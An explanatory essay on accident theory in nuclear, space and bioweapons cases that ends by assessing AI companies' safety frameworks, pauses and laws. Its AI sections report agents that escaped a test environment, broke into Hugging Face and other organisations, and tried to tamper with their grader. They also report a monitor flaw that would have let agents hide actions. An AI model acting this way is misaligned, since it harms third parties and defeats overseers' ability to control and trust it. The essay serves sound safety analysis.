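In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but it appeared closed because the light on the control panel showed only that the command to close had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency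 supply.

Perrow blamed a combination of two properties:

- **Interactive complexity.** Parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand.
- **Tight coupling.** Trouble in one part spreads to others so fast that there is little time to stop it.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom kill anyone. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail.

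More safety rules may not help a complex, tightly coupled system, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, added as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. The Chernobyl disaster began during a test of a safety measure. Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage both complexity and tight coupling, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures. He concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

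Dulac and colleagues accept much of this but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the main remedy he considered was redundancy (adding backups). Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or put more slack between its parts, and none of these makes the system more complex. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

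Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable gives no rate. A plant with a 1 in 10 chance of an accident each year and a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance will both have one eventually if they run forever. Someone deciding whether to allow a plant needs to know its annual chance of an accident.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. They looked at air traffic control, electricity networks, nuclear power stations and two aircraft carriers, as Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts. They became known as high-reliability theorists. According to a passage by the political scientist Scott Sagan in *High reliability organizations* (2019), they thought a well-designed organisation could make up for human weaknesses,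 and they didn't assume that people are perfectly rational.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described how carriers land aircraft on a crowded deck at sea with crews who are often young and soon move on. They credited constant training, several people checking the same thing, and a culture in which sailors look for mistakes and report them. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexible it was in practice. Even a junior sailor who saw a danger on deck could halt flight operations without asking permission. If they are right, an organisation can switch between central and local control as conditions change, which Perrow thought impossible.

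Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations don't test Perrow's theory, because their systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Both examples therefore fit Perrow's view that slack prevents accidents.

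The standard for high reliability was also low. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and hadn't. An organisation that carried out 100,000 dangerous operations a year and failed in one in every 20,000 could meet that standard and still have five catastrophes a year.

Aircraft carriers have become safer. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 7 in 2015. But we can't tell how much of the improvement came from culture, because carriers also acquired angled decks and better landing aids over this period, and the totals aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the units first studied may not have been typical of the larger organisations they belonged to.

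A culture of reliability can also lapse quickly. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and sank it. Crew members whose job included questioning the captain's actions had not done so. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes the submarine as changing from a high-reliability organisation to a low-reliability one within hours.

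### Two near-accidents with nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces. These forces had money, discipline, many backups and every reason to avoid an accident, so they should have had an excellent safety record if the high-reliability theorists were right. Sagan searched military archives for near-accidents that those theorists would not expect.

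One false alarm occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at a military command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the klaxon that ordered pilots to take off for war. Commanders had told the pilots that there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so the pilots assumed that an attack had begun and started the engines of interceptors armed with nuclear air-to-air rockets. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and stopped the planes before they took off.

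Popular versions exaggerate this story. Beach (2014) corrects the claim that the planes nearly took off at Duluth itself. The planes were fighters built to shoot down bombers, not bombers headed for the Soviet Union. The more immediate danger was that frightened pilots would fire at American aircraft while the Air Force had many more bombers in the air than usual. Even so, two sensible precautions (linking the bases' alarms and banning practice alerts) combined with a wiring mistake to convince pilots that the war had started.

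In the other case, the same safeguard reduced danger on one occasion and created it on another. The United States relied on a large radar at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles. If the station suddenly went silent, commanders would not know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a telephone line had failed. The Air Force therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling near Thule so that its crew could see whether the station was still standing.

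In November 1961, the communication lines failed. Officers believed they had several independent routes, but all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The crew of the B-52 near Thule then reported by radio that nothing had happened, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

On 21 January 1968, a B-52 on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the Thule base. The conventional explosives in its four nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the radar station, the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it would have gone silent together. If a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, sensors at the base would have reported that too, and every backup would then have pointed to a Soviet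 attack.

The 1961 failure shows why redundancy can protect less than it seems to. If two independent lines are each down 1 day in 1,000, both are down on the same day about once in a million days. If both also pass through a relay station that fails 1 day in 10,000, they are down together about once in 10,000 days, or about a hundred times as often.

Sagan later applied this thinking to guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warning that hiring more of them can increase the danger. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for terrorists, the chance of at least one traitor is about 1 percent with ten guards and 5 percent with fifty. The extra forty are worth having only if they would stop enough outside attacks to outweigh that added risk.

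### What Sagan concluded and how others replied

Sagan found that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Redundancy had sometimes caused the danger, and military discipline had encouraged officers to protect their units by covering up mistakes, so the organisation learned less than it should have. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan says the officers did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. He did not think they were incompetent. Politicians had asked them to be always ready to launch nuclear weapons and never to have a serious accident, and he thought no organisation could fully do both.

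La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed accidents were impossible. They had wanted to explain how some organisations do so well, and saw no contradiction between that and studying why others fail. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts the aims of their project and how other researchers received it. Perrow still insisted later that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009) responds to that claim.

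A defender of the high-reliability view can also point out that someone at Volk Field made a phone call and the mistake was caught. The events can therefore be described as showing either a system so complex that a bear could set off a war alert or a system with enough checks to catch the mistake. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how likely the last check was to fail, and a single case in which it worked isn't enough to establish that. Sagan's cases are much better evidence for the narrower claim that safety rules can create dangers their designers didn't foresee.

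### Launch on warning

Institutions sometimes accept a known risk of accident for the sake of deterrence, as the United States did by keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. According to the National Security Archive, General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, saw the practice as insurance against a surprise attack on his bases. In January 1961 one of these planes broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs came close to detonating. The flights continued for another seven years, through a crash in Spain in 1966, and ended only after the Thule crash, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013).

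Launch on warning is a rule of this kind that still matters. It means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. The United States began deploying missiles that could launch within minutes around 1960, and its early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive.

The argument for launching missiles on warning of an attack starts from their vulnerability, since missiles in silos can't move. If an enemy thinks it could destroy most of them in a first strike, it may be tempted to try during a crisis. If it expects the silos to be empty by the time its warheads arrive, that temptation disappears. On this argument, launching on warning makes nuclear war less likely, and waiting for proof of an attack encourages one.

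Warning systems can be wrong, however. In November 1979, American command posts received false signs of a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had put a realistic training tape into the computer running the warning system, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes. Missile crews got a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile from an American submarine, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the operators.

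Officers recognised both false alarms in time, but they did so when few people expected a nuclear attack. Suppose a convincing false alarm has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any month, and a real attack would always set off the alarm. If the chance of an attack that month is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. If a severe crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 percent, the same alarm has about a 50 percent chance of being real. False alarms in calm years therefore make the rule look safer than it would be in a crisis.

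Whether the rule makes war less likely overall depends on how much deterrence it adds. Suppose there is one serious false alarm every ten years, with a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a launch. That adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual probability of nuclear war, so the rule is worth having only if it reduces the annual probability of a deliberate attack by more than that. For a country with missile submarines that an enemy can't find, the gain in deterrence is probably small, because an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face devastating retaliation. The gain could be much larger for a country with only a few silos and no reliable submarines.

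A government can get some of the deterrent benefit of launching on warning, without all of the risk, by keeping the ability to do so but planning to wait. This is possible because deterrence depends on what an enemy believes, while the danger of an accident depends on what commanders would actually do. The United States moved in this direction in its 2022 nuclear policy review, when it kept the option but said it did not rely on it. But some of the deterrence would be lost if this convinced an enemy that the missiles would still be in their silos when its warheads landed.

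### A launch that followed the rules

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber rings should have sealed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had recommended against launching in cold weather.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the decision to launch the shuttle resulted from the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of breaches of a safety standard because earlier breaches did no visible harm. Many people had concluded instead that managers under schedule pressure knowingly broke safety rules. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion but changed her mind after years of reading NASA's records and interviewing participants.

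| When | Sign of danger | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In tests, the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing | Engineers accepted the joint because the second ring backed up the first |
| 1981 | Hot gas damaged a ring on the second flight | They changed the putty that protected it, and calculated that a ring could seal with even more damage |
| 1982–83 | Tests suggested that the second ring might not seal | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the requirement for one |
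| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, investigators found soot beyond the first ring | They treated such cold weather as unlikely to recur |
| Mid-1985 | On a different joint, gas had burned through one ring and damaged the second | NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |
| 27 January 1986 | Forecasters expected freezing temperatures | After a long telephone conference, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch |

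Vaughan found that people followed the written procedure at each step. They reported the problem, analysed it, presented the result at a formal review and signed off on the risk. NASA's rules allowed waivers, so actions that looked like violations to outsiders complied with the rules. Each decision also changed the standard for the next one. In 1977 nobody expected gas to reach the rings, but a few years later engineers were asking only whether the damage was within the range they had already accepted.

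On the last night too, NASA expected engineers to support a recommendation with measurements, and Thiokol's engineers had only a few. They proposed waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), but NASA's managers objected that rings had also been damaged at 75°F. The engineers felt strongly that the cold was dangerous, but this did not count as evidence.

Vaughan rejected the view that the managers had knowingly broken the rules, for several reasons. They had reported the damage to their superiors in earlier reviews. Some of the engineers who objected in 1986 had themselves recommended accepting the risk before. A manager who expected the Shuttle to explode would have had nothing to gain from launching it. She thought schedule pressure had mostly worked by shaping what everyone regarded as normal.

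Others still put more blame on the managers. The USDA Forest Service quotes the philosopher Robert Allinson, who calls the faulty joint the "proximate cause" and the decision to launch without enough regard for safety the "primary cause". Vaughan's account also makes the analysis of the evidence hard to excuse. The presidential commission on the accident found damage to the joints' rings after all four flights at 63°F or below, but after only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The people on the telephone mainly discussed the flights with damage, and so missed the pattern.

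Those seven safe returns also offered little reassurance, because by the usual statistical standard they are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 35 percent on each flight with such damage.

In 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return because foam from its fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Dulac and colleagues point out that NASA had known about falling foam for two decades without managing to stop it. NASA had also given Shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station. A second accident with the same pattern makes Vaughan's mechanism more credible, although both accidents happened at NASA.

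### A ban that one of its sponsors broke

NASA's engineers followed rules that let them accept too much risk. The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty it had helped to write. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for use as weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

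Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The wider weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the official log, so the next shift started the machines without a filter. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

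One reading is that the treaty had no effect and the Soviet programme would have grown anyway. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and had its own reasons to continue. Its biologists wanted money to catch up in genetics, and its leaders suspected that the United States was cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has reported that the FBI strengthened this suspicion by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about a secret American programme.

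The treaty may still have restrained other countries. Almost every state has joined, and none openly admits to having biological weapons. Even those that broke the ban hid their programmes, which suggests that they expected consequences if they were caught. But the two most capable Western countries, Britain and the United States, ended their offensive programmes before the treaty existed. Britain had given up its programme by the end of the 1950s, and President Nixon ended the American one in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made it seem unnecessary. The treaty can't have caused those decisions, though it probably made them harder to reverse and may have discouraged countries that had never started a programme.

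The treaty plausibly made the Soviet programme more secretive, and therefore more dangerous once it existed. The Soviet government could not tell doctors in Sverdlovsk what they were treating without admitting to a violation. A less favourable and less plausible reading is that the treaty encouraged the programme to expand, because Western governments had less reason to look for a programme that Moscow had promised not to have, and Soviet commanders could expect to be almost alone in possessing such weapons. The programme did expand just after signature, but advances in genetics made the weapons more attractive in the same years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the treaty caused the expansion.

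These readings can all be partly true, since the treaty could have restrained some countries while having no effect on another or making its programme more dangerous. Suppose that without a treaty, 12 countries would have weapons programmes, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of a catastrophic release. With the treaty, only four have programmes, but secrecy makes one of these ten times as dangerous. The expected number of catastrophic releases then rises slightly, from 0.012 to 0.013 a year, even though the treaty has stopped two-thirds of the programmes. If secrecy only doubled the danger of that programme, the expected number would instead fall to 0.005 a year. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the evidence seems to best support the second reading for most countries and some mixture of the other two for the Soviet Union.

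It is also uncertain how much inspectors would have achieved. After a Soviet scientist defected and described the programme, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw much that worried them, but their hosts denied everything, and making a vaccine takes much the same equipment as growing a weapon. Inspections would have made cheating more expensive and harder to hide, but might well not have proved it.

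### Colliders that no court would judge

Hardly any rules covered the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Colliders smash particles together at very high energies, and a few critics feared that the collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more of itself. They worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which started in New York State in 2000, and later about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva.

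Nearly all physicists consider the danger negligible, mainly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature.

On the legal question of who should check this reasoning, Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, finds that American law left the decision almost entirely to the agency that wanted to run the experiment. People generally can't sue the federal government unless a statute allows it. One such statute excludes an agency's discretionary decisions and provides only for damages after the harm, which no one could claim if the experiment killed everyone. Another lets courts review how agencies make rules but barely covers dangerous activities that agencies carry out themselves.

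Johnson contrasts the New York collider with private companies, which American regulators often act against when their activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. The collider started up after one risk model had put the probability of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the laboratory's report called "a comfortable margin of error". That figure was the most pessimistic limit from one line of argument, not an estimate of the actual risk, and other arguments were much more reassuring. But a real 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone would mean more than 700,000 expected deaths.

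In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who claimed that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it until the American government had studied its environmental effects. The court dismissed the case because the government had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost, which was too small a share for the law requiring such studies to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It found the alleged danger too speculative, and added that the United States did not control the collider, so the lack of a study could not be the cause of any harm. European courts turned away similar complaints, and no court held a trial on whether the physicists' safety argument was sound.

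This is a case of omission, which Liu and colleagues call a passive vulnerability, because the supposed weakness was that nobody had set up an independent review. Such a review would have barely lowered the probability of catastrophe from these particular colliders, since they posed almost no danger. But other experiments lack independent review too. Johnson mentions government laboratories that alter the genes of deadly viruses, where the danger is much better established.

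A review could also be useful when the estimated risk is tiny, because the estimate may be wrong. Suppose a safety report gives the probability of disaster as one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious error, and the true risk in that case would be 1 in 10,000, the possibility of error adds one in 10 million to the risk, which is a hundred times the figure in the report.

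Johnson thinks judges should be able to hear such cases, because scientists who want to run an experiment have an interest in finding it safe. Critics could object that judges can't follow the physics, and that the experts who can are often colleagues of the people under review. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, proposes that a court or international body judge the reliability of the safety assessment without ruling on the physics. It would consider three things: whether the assessors were independent, whether they had made errors before, and whether the theories they used were well established. Such a body could still delay useful research for no reason. It would also need the power to act, which an American court did not have over a machine in Europe.

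## What AI companies' promises and AI laws have done so far

Until recently, the companies that build the most advanced AI models decided for themselves how much danger was acceptable. Since 2023 they have published promises about catastrophic risk, and since 2025 some governments have turned parts of those promises into law. There is evidence of some things companies did after making a promise or coming under a law, but seldom of what they would have done otherwise, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

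### How a company safety framework works

The most important voluntary commitments in AI are safety frameworks, in which a company sets out in advance how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. A typical framework has these parts:

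- **A capability threshold.** This is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as guiding someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon.
- **A required safeguard.** Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain protections in place, such as filters on its answers and security against thieves who might copy it.
- **A decision to pause.** If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or stops training.

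Suppose a company trains a model with a dangerous ability, and its tests detect the ability 80 percent of the time. When they do, adequate safeguards are ready 70 percent of the time, and if they aren't, the company pauses half the time. The company's safety framework then contains the danger with a probability of 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 68 percent. If the company never paused, the figure would be 56 percent. If it still paused half the time but had perfect tests, the figure would be 85 percent, so a promise to pause does little without good tests.

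Anthropic's framework probably affected how the company handled its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the stricter filters and security that the framework required. But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added similar protections to one of its products about two months later under a different framework. Both companies might have done much the same without a written rule, simply to avoid a scandal.

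### How well companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. They applied a detailed scoring guide to what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent. The companies did worst on their promise to protect models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

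These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its models well gets zero if it publishes nothing about its security. A company also scores well if it describes excellent security and then neglects it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. For its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had experts grade seven companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

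In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) concluded that OpenAI's chief executive could still approve the release of a very dangerous model under the framework. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

None of these studies measures what the promises changed. That would require scores from before the promises were made, or from similar companies that made none. A company that scores 80 percent may have been doing everything it got credit for before it promised anything, just as some governments lift their restrictions before they sign a treaty that requires it.

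### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker one, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

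Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best AI models. In the race models, this usual argument against one-sided restraint holds only if the remaining competitors are much more reckless and don't become more careful when the pressure eases.

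Chris Painter, of the AI testing organisation METR, worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. Under the new condition, the promise also stops applying when a competitor is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

How much protection this removed depends on what Anthropic would do without the old pledge. In the example above, if the company pauses 40 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, the framework's success rate falls from 68 to about 66 percent. If it never pauses, the rate falls to 56 percent. Nine months later Anthropic delayed training, which is some evidence for the smaller loss.

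### The July incident and the pauses

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to tamper with the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet.

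Other companies soon reported their own incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported one case. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Under voluntary reporting, the public therefore did not learn of the Gemini break-ins for about four months.

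The companies then made several decisions to slow down:

| Decision in 2026 | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access |
| OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No end date given | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
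| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

An incident clearly prompted OpenAI's pause. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October. Closing an escape route reduces danger, though the account is OpenAI's own.

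In an earlier review, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in a different part of OpenAI's defences, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

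It is harder to say what caused Anthropic's delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data, until January at the earliest. No law required this. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. But in September he had argued that the whole industry should slow down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development, so the attack probably influenced him at least indirectly.

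Anthropic used the delay to move dozens of engineers to safety and security from work on improving its models' abilities, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. The company said it would extend the delay if its security had not improved enough by January.

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much these decisions show, because nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original start date and the company alone will judge when it is ready. The post does accept that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The best outside evidence for this voluntary pause therefore comes from a binding law on share sales.

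Amodei says American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up about 12 to 23 percent of that lead over Chinese companies. OpenAI says that its September pause also had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

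### Can competition make companies safer?

Amodei thinks companies can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a safety practice attracts new employees to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there also pushes its rivals to build more powerful models faster. Whether the strategy lowers the risk depends on which effect is larger. If better practices cut the danger of each model by 20 percent but competition brings a dangerous model two years closer, society has less time to prepare for a somewhat safer technology. Amodei gives examples of Anthropic's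 influence but doesn't measure how much the company speeds up its rivals.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their present order would benefit the leading company, even if that company is sincere about safety.

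### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

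Amodei says the accord called for steps like the "embedded evaluators" he had proposed earlier that month. These are outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has since begun working with some, but it had promised to do so before the accord existed, so this can't be credited to the accord. Any effect would have to appear at companies that had not already planned such steps, and two months was too short to tell whether there was one.

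An accord of this kind could also do harm if Congress treats it as a substitute for a law. Even a weak promise of audits is probably a little better than no agreement, but it would leave people less safe than compulsory audits would. Amodei himself wrote in November that only legislation could ensure that companies in general comply.

### Whether AI companies are drifting towards an accident

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI companies work under the conditions that preceded earlier technological disasters. They extend Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damage to the Shuttle's joints. They draw four mechanisms from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and look for each in AI development.

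| Mechanism | Earlier case | What they see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed schedule forced engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles |
| False assurance from success | Each Shuttle that returned made the next launch easier to approve | Each model released without a disaster makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
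| Structural secrecy (divided work keeps warnings from people who could act) | Reactor operators dealt with faults informally and didn't report them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies write, apply and enforce their own frameworks |

The Boeing case is the closest parallel to AI. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 because software pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. Boeing had gradually given this software more control over the plane, judging each change acceptable, while letting it rely on a single sensor. The American aviation regulator had let Boeing's staff do much of the certification work, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

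Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. Their AI examples are safety researchers who resigned in public, models that passed their tests but behaved badly in other ways, and the Hugging Face attack. They want safety staff who don't answer to the managers under pressure to release a product, and a body like the one that investigates American air accidents. They also propose anonymous, no-fault reporting of incidents, which would reduce the incentive to hide them.

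They admit that their evidence doesn't prove that AI companies are drifting. One would also expect resignations and revised policies from organisations that are learning. AI failures are harder to inspect than a damaged rubber ring, and AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did. Three disasters can't show how often drift ends badly. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same patterns in every industry it covered. Those industries included aviation, which is very safe, so the patterns alone can't predict a catastrophe.

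Their most useful suggestion is to check what prompts companies to change their policies. Companies that are learning should change them when new facts about safety emerge, while companies that are drifting should loosen them when competitors catch up. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge in February fit drift, as does the clause that lets OpenAI respond to a rival's lower standards. The pauses after July fit learning. These decisions are too few to show whether companies are learning or drifting, but someone could systematically compare the policies' public revision histories.

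### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have all turned some of these promises into legal duties.

| Law | Main duties | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
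| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has added a law on audits. Audits can address the main weakness of California's approach, which is that companies mostly describe their own conduct. How much audits add will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors can see models before release.

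A company with yearly sales of $40 billion could owe up to $1.2 billion in penalties in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. It might earn far more than $1 million by releasing a model a week early. European regulators can also evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

California's law works mainly by making companies keep their own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A year earlier, such a breach would have been embarrassing but not illegal. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because it holds them to what they write.

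California's duty to report incidents also has a gap, because a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack would have to qualify in another way, for example because a model had deceived its developer and made a catastrophe much more likely.

The present law is probably safer than no law and weaker than a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

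### What enforcement there has been

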